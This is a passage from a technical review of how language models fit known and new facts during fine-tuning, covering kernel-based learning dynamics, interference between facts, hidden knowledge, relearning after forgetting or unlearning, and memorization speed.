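Here *η* is the learning rate. *G* is the gap between the model's prediction for the trained example and its target, so it approaches zero as the target's predicted probability approaches 1. *K*, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the scores for the two inputs respond to changes in the parameters. If *K* is zero, training on one example does not change the prediction for the other. *A* adjusts for the model's current prediction for *x*ₒ, since an answer with a probability already near 1 can hardly become more probable.

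The formula describes the prediction of a single token. Because a whole response is harder to analyze, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula only to the first token. In the two-answer toy model, when the trained and observed examples are the same, *A* reduces to 1 − *p*, *ηK* to *k*, and *G* to 1 − *p*. Their product, *k*(1 − *p*)², is the rate at which the loss falls.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, his doctoral thesis, adds up these effects over an epoch and separates an example's push on itself from the pushes of all the others. In the toy model, that gives

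d*m*ₒ/d*t* = *k*(1 − *p*ₒ) + Σᵤ *k*ₒᵤ(1 − *p*ᵤ)

where *k*ₒᵤ is the effect of training on example *u* on the margin of example *o*. It is positive when the training helps, negative when it interferes and zero when the two are unrelated. If the other examples are about as far from their targets as example *o*, the factors 1 − *p*ᵤ and 1 − *p*ₒ are roughly equal, and the equation reduces to the original one with a larger constant:

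*k*_eff = *k* + Σᵤ *k*ₒᵤ

Even tiny overlaps between examples can add up to a large speedup when there are many examples. Suppose training on each of 1,000 other examples moves a known example's margin 0.2% as much as training on the known example itself does. Together they contribute 2*k*, so the effective constant is 3*k* and the time to fit an answer that starts at probability 0.2 drops from 2.14/*k* to 0.71/*k*. An isolated new fact that starts at 0.001 and has no such overlaps still needs 7.91/*k*. It therefore takes about 11 times as long to fit as the known example, up from 3.7 times without the overlaps.

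Much of what question-and-answer examples share is their format. A pretrained model may continue a question with another question or a long paragraph, when the answers in the training set are short names. Suppose it answers in the expected form with probability 0.1, and an answer in that form is correct with probability 0.9 for a known fact and 0.001 for an unknown one. The probability of the target answer is then 0.09 for the known fact and 0.0001 for the unknown one at the start of training. Once the model has learned to use the expected form nearly every time, these probabilities rise to about 0.9 and 0.001.

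Learning the format has multiplied both probabilities by ten and lowered both losses by 2.3 nats, but only the known example is fitted. For that example, the model had only the format left to learn, and it could learn that from every other example in the set. To fit the unknown example, the model must still learn to link one particular name to one particular answer, and most of the other examples don't help with that.

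The best evidence for this kind of help comes from facts outside the training set, because any improvement on them must come from training on other data. In Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment with gene codes, most of the withheld codes that became correct were ones the model had sometimes produced in sampling. Kaplan and colleagues also saw an improvement when they fine-tuned the smallest Qwen model on Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. Its accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from 82.1% to 86.9% by the third epoch before declining. That gain is only about 11 of the 229 test questions, so it is weak evidence on its own.

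Kaplan and colleagues also tracked the model's internal representations of real places that were not in the training set. Within the first epoch, these representations drifted by about 5% in cosine distance, regardless of which made-up places the model was trained on. They attribute this early drift to learning the format.

Ren's equation also gives a reason for the order in which changes happen. As the model fits more of the other examples, their gaps shrink and they help less. In a small three-category classification task, Ren followed an example whose label conflicted with the labels of similar examples. The network's prediction first moved toward the similar examples' label. After the network had fitted those examples, their influence weakened, and the prediction turned toward the example's own label. Fine-tuning on a mixture of known and new facts could similarly start with shared changes,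 such as the format, and make changes specific to each fact later. The curves for known and unknown examples fit this explanation, but they fit one based on distance equally well.

A constant *k*_eff also assumes that examples keep affecting each other in the same way throughout training. In a network trained on handwritten digits, Ren found that an update on a 4 strongly affected predictions for a 9 and hardly affected predictions for a 0. After a messy early phase, the ranking of these effects stayed fairly steady. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) credits Ren and Sutherland with confirming that the relative influence between examples also stays roughly stable in language-model fine-tuning.

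*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) reports contrary evidence from a network learning a hierarchy of categories. Examples of dogs help the network learn about sparrows while it is learning to tell animals from plants, then hinder it when it is learning to tell mammals from birds. Similarly, in fine-tuning, two questions about birthplaces may help each other while the model learns to answer with a place name, then interfere when it has to learn a different place for each person. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this kind of interference explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with a fact from the training response to another.

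Kaplan and colleagues tested interference directly by varying how closely new facts resembled old ones. They trained the model on made-up places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had name-like labels made from pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the set of countries and the training procedure were the same for both. The model learned all of the made-up facts in both cases, even when there were a million. With a million facts, learning the name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out real places by 39 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for random identifiers.

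They then made two intermediate kinds of label by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers. The next table shows the results of training on 10,000 facts with each kind of label. The researchers measured the labels' similarity to real city names in the pretrained model.

| Labels of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on held-out real places |
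|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Inventing the countries' names as well made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the place and not on the answer. To explain this, Kaplan and colleagues model factual memory as a table of associations between keys (the internal representations of places) and answers. In their model, a training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old fact by

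*η* · (effect on the answer's score) · (overlap between the two keys)

This has the same structure as Ren and Sutherland's formula, with the overlap between keys in place of *K*. Because the experiment varied only the place labels, it is good causal evidence that updates carry over between facts in proportion to their overlap. But it measured forgetting, not learning speed. The model eventually learned every new fact in both the name-like and random-identifier groups, and the published results don't show which group it learned sooner.

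### Different parts of the network

Transformer language models alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, for example from a person's name to the place where the answer will appear. Feed-forward layers process each position separately, and earlier research has found that they behave like a store of facts, returning associated information when they receive a representation of a name. Fitting a known fact might require changing only how the model retrieves and presents it, while fitting a new one requires changing the store.

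Kaplan and colleagues tested this by freezing parts of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and training the rest on the same mixture of known and unknown facts. The model's feed-forward layers contain three sets of weights. Two ("gate" and "up") expand the representation, and the third ("down") compresses it back.

| Parts trained | Accuracy on new facts | Accuracy on known training facts | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
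|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Gate and up weights only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| Down weights only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |

With only the attention layers trainable, the model fitted nearly all of the known facts and almost none of the new ones. So the model can learn to reproduce known answers without being able to store new facts.

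However, training the feed-forward layers alone was enough for both known and new facts, and it produced slightly better accuracy on known facts than training attention alone. The results therefore don't show that attention handles known facts while the feed-forward layers handle new ones. When all the layers are trained, as in ordinary fine-tuning, either attention or the feed-forward layers could be mainly responsible for fitting known examples. The division of roles within the feed-forward layers isn't clear-cut either, since neither group of weights came close to storing the new facts without the other.

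Which parameters can change matters more here than how many, so the result isn't mainly due to the feed-forward layers containing several times as many parameters as the attention layers. In another experiment, Kaplan and colleagues applied LoRA to every part of the network. The smallest version trained far fewer parameters than the attention layers contain, but the model still learned about 95% of the new facts.

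An explanation based on distance is harder to rule out. The constant *k* is a sum over all the trainable parameters, so freezing any of them makes it smaller for every example, known or unknown. HighlyKnown facts start almost fitted, so a small *k* would still be enough to finish fitting them. New facts start much farther away and might not be fitted before training ends. The accuracies in the table don't show whether an attention layer is unable to store new facts or would just store them very slowly. Running attention-only training for longer, or with a higher learning rate, would help settle this.

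Kaplan and colleagues' appendices are also inconsistent about how well training attention alone protects old facts. In the results above, held-out accuracy is 93.1% when all attention weights are trainable, about as high as when any single part of the attention layers is trained. But in discussing their results for larger models, Kaplan and colleagues write that training the full attention block still causes forgetting, and that only training a single part of it prevents this.

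*How do language models learn facts?* provides evidence on how retrieval machinery affects learning speed during pretraining. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial biographies of, typically, 64,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace, a university and an employer. The models quickly learned which answers were common overall. Their performance then plateaued at the level achievable from these overall frequencies alone, and they began to learn facts about particular people only after the plateau. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

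The researchers attribute the plateau to the model still forming the attention patterns that connect a name to the place in the text where it must predict the person's birthplace or employer. Until those connections exist, the corrections from a wrong prediction are spread over irrelevant words instead of reaching the name. To test this, they trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained model, because at that stage the model attended to the type of attribute and ignored the name.

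This experiment is the most direct demonstration that the machinery can control learning speed, because the researchers changed the machinery and then measured the speed. But it doesn't explain why new facts are learned slowly in fine-tuning, because the machinery is already in place by then. When the researchers fine-tuned their models on new people, the attention patterns hardly changed, even though the models quickly forgot the old people. The researchers reproduced the fast forgetting and slow learning in a tiny network with no attention layers, trained to associate random keys with one of 30 values. They conclude that both problems arise mainly in the feed-forward layers.

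They also found that as soon as a model learned facts about individuals in pretraining, it became overconfident about individuals it had never seen, and did worse on them than if it had guessed from the overall frequencies. It therefore began fine-tuning with confident wrong answers about the new people. In the toy model, this means the target starts farther away than it would if the model knew nothing about the person. A model with no idea which of 200 equally common universities a person attended would give the right one a probability of 0.005, and fitting it would take 6.3/*k* in the toy model. If misplaced confidence in another university cuts that probability to 0.0005 (a figure chosen for illustration), fitting takes 8.6/*k*.

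### What the experiments tested

The arithmetic behind the distance explanation is hard to doubt. If two examples have the same *k*, the one with the lower starting probability will take longer to fit. But nobody in these studies varied starting probability alone and measured fitting time, so there is no good estimate of how much of the observed gap comes from differences in starting probability.

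One experiment in *How do language models learn facts?* comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the right answers' starting probability, because the researchers controlled what the model had seen. They pretrained a model on 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the rest. After pretraining, the model got about half of the less frequent people's attributes right. Fine-tuning on those people raised this to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse that followed fine-tuning on entirely new people. Previous exposure therefore changed the effect of fine-tuning. But exposure may have improved the model's representations of the names as well as making the right answers more probable, so the result can't be attributed to starting probability alone.

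The claim that examples affect one another has firmer experimental support. The model did better on withheld facts when it trained on other facts, and changing the overlap between names changed the amount of interference. To show whether this affects fitting speed, researchers would need to put the same known fact in one training set with many similar questions and another with few, then compare how soon the model fits it. The fact should take longer to fit in the set with few similar questions if shared updates matter, and equally long in both if distance is the whole explanation.

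The freezing experiments show that the model can fit known facts under conditions in which it fails to fit new ones. These experiments intervened on parts of the model, so they are stronger evidence than the curves, but they measured final accuracy rather than fitting time. The attention-pattern experiment did measure learning speed, in a 44-million-parameter model during pretraining.

A single example's fitting time is hard to interpret because it depends on both distance and *k*. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.001 will reach 0.5 as soon as one that starts at 0.2 if its *k* is 3.7 times as large. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's regression suggests that *k* does differ between examples, since codes linked to more diseases were learned faster even after controlling for latent knowledge. If an evaluator measures the starting probability before training, the fitting time then provides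 information about *k*, which may reflect some trace of the fact in the network, or only how much the example has in common with the rest of the training set.

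## Does fitting speed reveal knowledge that sampling the model misses?

Computing an answer's starting probability takes one pass through the model and no training, so measuring fitting speed is worthwhile only if it also detects facts that the model holds in some form but hardly shows in its answers. Researchers have found such facts in several models. Others have taught a model something, trained it further until it seemed to have forgotten, and measured how quickly it relearned the material.

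### What repeated sampling misses

The two main ways of labelling facts as unknown use different numbers of samples. SliCK uses 160, and Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi used 50. An answer that comes up in 1% of draws has a 20% chance (0.99^160) of never appearing in 160 independent draws, and a 61% chance of never appearing in 50. The next table gives the same calculation for other probabilities and for 1,000 draws.

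| Chance of the right answer per draw | Missed by 50 draws | Missed by 160 draws | Missed by 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | almost never | almost never |
| 1% | 61% | 20% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 85% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A run of wrong answers therefore only sets an upper limit on the probability of the right answer. With 95% confidence, that limit is about 1.9% for a run of 160 and about 5.8% for a run of 50.

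SliCK's real miss rate could be higher than the table implies, because its 160 samples come from only ten prompts, with 16 samples each, and so aren't independent. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 10% of samples after one in ten possible prompts, and never after the others. The average is still 1%, but the chance that all 160 samples miss the right answer rises from 20% to about 43%, because often none of the ten prompts helps.

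SliCK's low temperature also makes improbable answers less likely to be sampled. Suppose a correct one-token answer has a probability of 1% at temperature 1, a wrong answer has 50%, and many rare answers share the rest. At temperature 0.5, the correct answer's probability drops to about 0.04%, and there is a 94% chance that 160 samples will all miss it.

Even so, Gekhman and colleagues found that accuracy on Unknown test questions peaked at 3.2%, which suggests that sampling missed few answers the model could use. The model reached that figure only after 50 epochs of training on Unknown examples alone, while its accuracy on WeaklyKnown test questions rose as high as 17.2%. The researchers also compared SliCK with P(True), a method that takes less compute. It shows the model an answer and measures the probability the model gives to that answer being correct. When both methods labelled the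 same share of questions as unknown, the model later got far more of P(True)'s "unknown" questions right than of SliCK's.

This check tests whether training on other facts makes the model produce an answer that sampling missed. The test questions were never in the training set, so the check doesn't show whether the model would fit those facts quickly if trained on them directly. The model could still fail to produce an answer after 50 epochs of training on other questions, yet learn it in fewer passes than it would need for a fact it didn't know at all.

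Anyone who knows the target answer can calculate its probability without sampling, by giving the model the question followed by the answer and multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. This works as easily for a probability of 0.0001 as for one of 0.3. Fitting speed could easily reveal things that 160 samples miss, just by tracking differences among very small probabilities. A harder test is whether it reveals anything that the direct calculation misses.

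### Facts that models hold but almost never state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that doesn't appear in output probabilities at all. They put about 1,700 questions to three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a performer's record label or a product's manufacturer, because such answers are hard to guess. For each question, the researchers generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1, and another language model marked them against the reference answer. If the reference answer was not among the generated answers, the researchers added it.

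They then scored every answer on the list and measured knowledge of a question as

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

A *K* of 1 means that every correct answer outranks every wrong one. *K* depends on the scoring method. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer or P(True). The internal score came from a probe, a linear classifier that estimates whether an answer is correct from the model's hidden state after the model has processed the question and answer. The researchers trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model could already answer.

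The probe ranked answers better than the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap in *K* averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 to 57% for Gemma 2. The researchers call this gap hidden knowledge.

All 1,000 samples were wrong for 56% of the questions. In 9% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer, but the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate. If both figures are shares of all the questions, the probe could identify the answer from the model's internal states for roughly one in six of the questions where every sample was wrong. The 9% falls to 7.2% under a stricter definition that also requires the model to give the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

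One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It gave "Volvo" 0.012 and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", almost nothing. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, "Volvo" second and every BMW answer below them. "Volvo" appeared in the samples, and the marking model accepted it, but SliCK's exact matching would have counted it as wrong. Measuring the probability of only one wording can also miss correct answers that are worded differently.

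The probe shows that the model can recognize a right answer, which is easier than recalling it. The probe reads a state that the model computed after seeing the answer, whereas fitting requires the model to produce the answer from the question. An answer that starts with a probability near zero needs a large increase whether or not the model would recognize it, so hidden knowledge would speed up fitting only if it made each update more effective. *Inside-Out* tested recognition and selection without fine-tuning the models on these answers, so it doesn't show whether hidden knowledge has this effect. A single marking error can turn a perfect ranking into an imperfect one or the reverse, which makes the 9% less reliable than the 40% average gap.

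### Teaching, forgetting and relearning

Researchers can only estimate which facts a model learned in pretraining. Relearning experiments avoid this problem because the researchers teach the model a fact themselves, train it on other material until it forgets the fact, and then teach the fact again.

The method comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published a study of his own memory in 1885. He learned lists of meaningless syllables until he could recite them, waited, and learned them again. If a list took 20 repetitions the first time and 12 the second, the savings were 8 repetitions, or 40%. Savings can show that a person retains some memory of material they can no longer recall or even recognize. The measure needs a baseline. Ebbinghaus used his first attempt at each list, but a model may relearn a fact faster partly because it has already seen the name, the possible answers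 and the form of the question.

*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) built a baseline that removes most of those benefits. The experiment used a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 576 invented facts, such as that the element of an entity called Myrorak is zoridium. The facts were of six kinds, each with eight possible answers. Zhou discarded any candidate fact whose answer the model ranked first before training.

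In the learned history, one copy of the model then trained on "In the invented world, Myrorak's element is zoridium", along with a filler statement about Myrorak's registry code. In the control history, another copy trained on the same filler statement and a statement that a different entity, Dalooq, has zoridium as its element. Myrorak and zoridium therefore each appeared equally often in both histories, but they appeared together only in the learned history. Each fact was a learned fact in one run and a control fact in another, so a fact that happened to be easy could not favor either history.

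Both copies then trained on the same stream of about 3,000 new facts, with no review of the old ones. Zhou took the copies at step 100 of this stream and retaught each old fact separately, using two new statements of it and a fresh optimizer for each fact. In an ordinary training run, other examples also help the model fit a fact, which makes fitting speed harder to interpret. Retraining on each fact separately removes that help.

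Zhou measured progress with *L*, the same log-odds margin as in the two-answer toy model, except that *p* is now the right answer's share of the probability that the model gives to all eight valid answers. The gain after *u* updates is the rise in *L* since relearning began:

*g*(*u*) = *L*(*u*) − *L*(0)

Zhou averaged the gain over updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The savings for a fact are its average gain in the learned history minus its average gain in the control history. In an invented example, *L* starts at −1.0 in the learned history and averages 0.5 during relearning, a gain of 1.5. In the control history, it starts at −1.4 and averages −0.1, a gain of 1.3. The savings are 0.2 nats, which excludes the 0.4 difference between the starting values.

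The savings averaged 0.177 nats on 192 facts set aside for the final test. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave 0.160, 0.209 and 0.162, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. Zhou measured the gains with question wordings that did not appear in the relearning statements, so the model had learned more than to repeat two sentences.

Practice at the question itself might still explain the result, since only the learned copy had trained on statements about Myrorak's element. To test this, copies with a third training history first learned a wrong element for Myrorak. They showed no advantage over the control, with average savings of −0.002. But the wrong answer may have interfered with relearning and cancelled out a benefit from practice, so this comparison doesn't rule one out. In this second version of the experiment, the learned copies beat the control by 0.170 nats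 on average, but the confidence interval included zero in one of the three repetitions.

### Removing the head start

The model had only partly forgotten the learned facts when relearning began. At step 100, the right answer's margin was still 0.38 to 0.43 nats higher in the learned history than in the control, so its odds were about 1.5 times as high. The difference in margin is more than twice the savings. Subtracting each copy's starting value removes this difference, but not any effect that a better start has on later gains.

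In the toy model, a better start makes later gains smaller, or leaves them unchanged if the optimizer rescales the updates, so the head start alone wouldn't produce positive savings. Zhou's measurements include an extreme case of the same tendency. Savings were −4.89 nats immediately after teaching, before any forgetting, because the learned copy was already close to certain and had little left to gain.

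Zhou also checked the effect of the head start statistically, with a regression across facts:

*s* = *a* + *b* · *d*

Here *s* is a fact's savings and *d* is its head start, meaning how much better the learned copy did on that fact before relearning, measured with separate wordings. The intercept *a* is the savings the line predicts for a fact with no head start. In the first repetition, the slope *b* was −0.181, the average savings were 0.160 nats, and the average head start was about 0.4 nats, so *a* is roughly 0.160 + 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.23 nats. The adjustment makes the savings larger here because facts with bigger head starts tended to have smaller savings.

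The intercept was positive in every fit, and in two of the three repetitions it exceeded the unadjusted savings. A second method drew a smooth curve of gain against starting level for each history and compared the curves at equal starting levels. It gave 0.222, 0.264 and 0.248 nats. Both methods are weak where few facts have similar starting levels in the two histories, because the line or curve must then extend beyond most of the data. They also adjust only for the behavior Zhou measured.

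Zhou therefore claims only that, in this model and training setup, a partly forgotten fact is faster to relearn than a matched fact that the model never learned, and that measured differences in starting behavior don't explain this. Zhou doesn't claim to have removed every difference in behavior, or to know where in the network the trace of the forgotten fact lies. An attempt to make the forgetting complete by training on wrong answers at a higher learning rate failed. Although it reduced the gap to 0.09 nats, it left both copies guessing at random and ruined the model's predictions generally.

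The savings are also small in practice. A fact from a separate, never-seen set needed about four updates to reach a 90% share of the probability. Having learned a fact before saved 0.69 of an update, about 18% of that number. This figure includes the benefit of starting closer to the threshold, so the part that starting behavior can't explain is probably smaller.

This signal is weak for any single fact. The confidence intervals for the three repetitions imply that savings varied between facts with a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 nats, several times the average. If that variation roughly follows a bell curve, the learned copy gained more than the control on only about 58 to 60% of facts, compared with 50% by chance. The comparison also requires a matched copy of the model that never learned the fact, which someone studying a pretrained model doesn't have.

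### A forgotten language

Forgetting was much closer to complete in an experiment on speech recognition. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) wanted to explain why people adopted from abroad as young children can relearn the sounds of their birth language faster than others learn them, even when they remember nothing of the language. The usual explanation is a biological window in early childhood. They trained models with 109 million parameters to transcribe one language, then switched abruptly to another. The learning rate didn't fall in later training, so early experience couldn't persist just because the model had stopped changing.

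In the main example, researchers trained a model on German and then on French. Within 4,000 updates on French, its accuracy at predicting the next piece of a German word fell to 25.9%. With shuffled audio, its accuracy was 25.4%, so the part of the model that produces text was getting almost nothing from the sound. After full training in French, the model relearned German to 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model trained only on French needed.

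To test whether learning any second language early might have helped, the researchers added models that had switched from English to French. The German-to-French models still needed 12.8% fewer steps than these. Most of the advantage came from German itself, even though German and English share many sounds.

The researchers then swapped groups of layers between the German-to-French and French-only models. Swapping the lowest layers, which process sound before the model distinguishes individual speech sounds, left the smallest difference in relearning speed. This is causal evidence that a trace of the old training speeds up relearning, and it roughly locates the trace. However, the trace is of general features of German sound, and the experiment tested nothing like an isolated fact. The models also relearned from a large body of speech.

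Before any relearning, the researchers also detected remaining knowledge by training linear probes to identify German speech sounds from the models' hidden states. The probes did better on the lower layers of models that had once learned German. In a language model, measuring the probability of a sentence can also detect remaining knowledge. O'Neill (2026), in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?*, taught a model new facts one after another and tracked the probability of a standard sentence stating each fact. When the model had learned the facts from repeated statements and could no longer answer any question about them, the sentences still kept about 69% of their original gain in log-probability. The model mostly answered with the newest fact it had learned. An evaluator who tested only the model's answers might have concluded that fast relearning revealed knowledge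 other tests would miss, although measuring the sentences' probabilities would have shown it too.

### Relearning after deliberate unlearning

Machine unlearning is training meant to remove specified content, such as private data or dangerous knowledge, from a model while keeping its other abilities. Researchers often test it by training the model a little more and checking whether the content returns. If the model relearns the content faster than a model that never had it would learn it, unlearning probably hid the content without removing it.

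*Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 398 publicly released models that had unlearned facts about fictitious authors by one of eight methods. The researchers translated each model's intermediate states into words and measured how often a forgotten name or related word was still among the top candidates, counting only questions for which the word didn't appear in the output. In 85% of the models, this happened more often than in a model that had never trained on those authors.

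The researchers then fine-tuned some of the models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. Models with more internal access before this training recovered in fewer steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70. So recovery speed reflects something inside the model that its answers don't show, but the evidence that this goes beyond the model's visible behavior is weaker. When the researchers controlled for how well each model appeared to have forgotten and for its general performance, internal access still predicted how much the models recovered, with a correlation of 0.33. They report no such control for recovery speed.

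The relationship also disappears at the level of individual facts. Song and colleagues tested whether any measurement taken beforehand could predict which facts would return. They scored the predictions by how often a fact that returned ranked above one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The starting probability of the answer scored 0.582, and the measure of internal access they had specified in advance scored 0.504. Adding internal access to the other predictors improved the score by 0.0002.

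They suggest that unlearning disables a retrieval route that many facts share. Training on a few of those facts restores the route for all of them, and what happens during that training determines which facts reappear. If so, fast recovery is a property of the model as a whole, and a fact that comes back quickly wasn't necessarily better preserved than one that comes back slowly.

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that sentence form strongly affects the recovery of unlearned content. Earlier work had shown that such content can return after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it, and one benchmark study concluded that recovery depends on how close the new data is in topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that the benchmark's datasets differed in size, so some models had received more updates than others. With equal numbers of updates, most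 of the advantage of related topics vanished. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless filler text restored the unlearned content about as well as text about Harry Potter.

They then separated the effect of the training data's topic from that of its form. Their models had unlearned facts about ten fictitious authors, and the researchers tried to recover the authors' full names. A typical question asked for the name of the author born in Kuwait City on a given date, and the answer was a full sentence ending in "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti". One training set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other contained questions that asked for different authors' full names, in the same form as the target questions.

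Data with the same sentence form restored more of the missing names than data about the same authors did, under all three unlearning methods. In one case, after 50 unlearning steps, data about the same authors restored nothing even after long training, while data with the same sentence form restored names after a few updates.

The names appear to have come back because training on other sentences of the same form repaired the opening of each answer. As unlearning went on, the loss on this standard opening ("The full name of the fictitious author born in ... is") rose more than the loss on the name itself. The model had become bad at starting the sentence, so it never reached the name. When the researchers reworded the forgotten questions in many ways before unlearning, the two losses rose about equally and the names no longer came back after 50 unlearning steps.

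The missing names returned even though the new training data didn't contain them, which is good evidence that the models still held them. But slow recovery is poor evidence that a fact is gone, because the speed depended on whether the training data happened to repair the suppressed wording. Depending on the data, the same model could seem to have lost the names completely or could recover them easily.

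Fast relearning is also weaker evidence of a retained fact when the training data states the fact directly. Most of the words in a full-sentence answer are standard wording. If unlearning has suppressed that wording, the loss will fall sharply as the model recovers it, even if the model learns the name no faster than a new one. A never-taught fact in the same sentence form would show much of the same fall, so the fall doesn't prove that the model retained the fact. Zhou's experiment guards against this by giving both histories the same relearning statements, training only on the answer's tokens, and comparing the right answer only with other valid ones. Many relearning tests lack one or more of these precautions.

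### What speed adds in ordinary fine-tuning

The clearest evidence that fitting speed carries information beyond a model's starting behavior comes from experiments in which researchers controlled what a model had been trained on and compared it with a matched model without that training. Zhou found a small average effect across 192 invented facts, and Plantinga and colleagues found an effect for the sounds of a language. Among models that have undergone unlearning, differences in recovery speed between whole models are related to hidden traces, but attempts to predict the recovery of individual facts did little better than chance.

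The question is harder to answer for fine-tuning on facts from pretraining. The fourfold gap that Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured is inconclusive because sampling had already identified the faster codes before training. The extra speed of codes linked to more diseases could reflect knowledge that sampling missed or, equally, differences in starting probability too small for 50 draws to detect.

Researchers could test this directly using the facts that the *Inside-Out* probe ranked first but the models never stated. They could pair each of these hidden facts with one whose answer has the same tiny probability before fine-tuning but was ranked low by the probe, then fine-tune on each fact separately and compare how many updates it takes to fit. If the hidden facts were fitted sooner, fitting speed would reveal knowledge that neither sampling nor the answer's probability can. If there were no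 difference, the probe would still have found the hidden facts, and with less compute than training on them.

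## How does memorization blur the signal?

A model can fit a new example early by memorizing its wording. It then reproduces the training target but can't use the content in other wordings or tasks. Someone who treats fast fitting as a sign of elicitation would wrongly conclude that the model had learned the fact before fine-tuning.

Suppose a fine-tuned model answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County", as in its training example. Training accuracy is the same in three different cases. The model may have known this fact before fine-tuning. It may have learned it during fine-tuning, well enough to infer that Benedict is in Minnesota. Or it may have only memorized that string as the response to that exact question, and be unable to answer any other question about the town.

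A model can memorize a new string quickly if it is large or sees the string enough times. Fast fitting therefore doesn't reliably show that the model already knew the fact.

### What makes memorization fast

Larger models memorize faster. Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They counted how many passes through the text each model needed before its top prediction for the next token was correct 90% of the time. Larger models needed fewer passes, even at the same learning rate. A learning rate that was too low or too high slowed memorization, though less so in larger models. With a threshold of 40%, size made almost no difference, probably because the measure also counts tokens that any competent model of English would predict.

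Larger models also memorized more of the text before their predictions on unseen text started to worsen. A model can therefore memorize much of its training text without showing the usual sign of overfitting.

Tirumala and colleagues found that a small model memorized nouns, names and numbers fastest. Putting a unique number in front of each passage sped up memorization further. They suggest that names and numbers work like labels for the passages that contain them. Factual questions usually contain a name, and their answers are usually names or numbers, so the examples in fitting-speed experiments may be among the easiest to memorize.

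In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) pretrained three models on 83 billion tokens of mostly web text, in which selected book passages appeared between 1 and 128 times. They then gave each model part of a passage and compared its continuation with the original. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 64 exposures for substantial word-for-word recall, the 3-billion model about 32 and the 8-billion model about 16. After 128 exposures, the 8-billion model continued 248 of 500 passages for 8,000 tokens without an error, while the 3-billion model did so for 3.

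Xu and colleagues extrapolate that a 70-billion-parameter model might need only 2 or 3 exposures. Extending their three thresholds as a power law gives about 4, but both figures are guesses based on three models. Recall also dropped sharply when the prompt started partway into a passage instead of at its beginning, which suggests that the models had stored a sequence they could reproduce mainly from the start.

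Those experiments used long passages in pretraining. There is less evidence on new facts in fine-tuning, and it doesn't show the same trend. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught biomedical facts to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using a separate training run for the few facts behind each test question. Within this narrow range, larger models did not learn the facts faster overall.

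The training method affected fitting speed much more. On one set of questions, the models needed 2.1 to 2.6 epochs to recall all the new facts with full fine-tuning, and 9.8 to 10.9 epochs with LoRA at the same learning rate. The method changed fitting speed by about as much as latent knowledge did in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's experiment.

Repetition can help a small model match a larger one on the training examples without improving its results on new ones. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) reports on models that learned to return the right web page for a search query. After 16 exposures to each query-page pair, a model with 0.6 billion parameters ranked the right page first for 67.4% of its training queries. A model with 14 billion parameters reached 64.3% after only two exposures. On queries outside the training set, the larger model scored 22.1%. The small one scored 17.9% after two exposures and 14.5%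 after 16, barely above its 13.7% before training on these pairs.

If larger models need fewer exposures to memorize a new fact, the gap between known and unknown examples should narrow with scale, because models already fit known examples nearly as fast as possible. Suppose a known fact always takes one exposure, while a new fact takes 16 in a small model and 4 in a large one. The ratio falls from 16 to 4, so an early correct answer is weaker evidence that the larger model already knew the fact. No published study appears to measure this gap across a wide range of model sizes or count the exposures a current frontier model needs to memorize a new fact.

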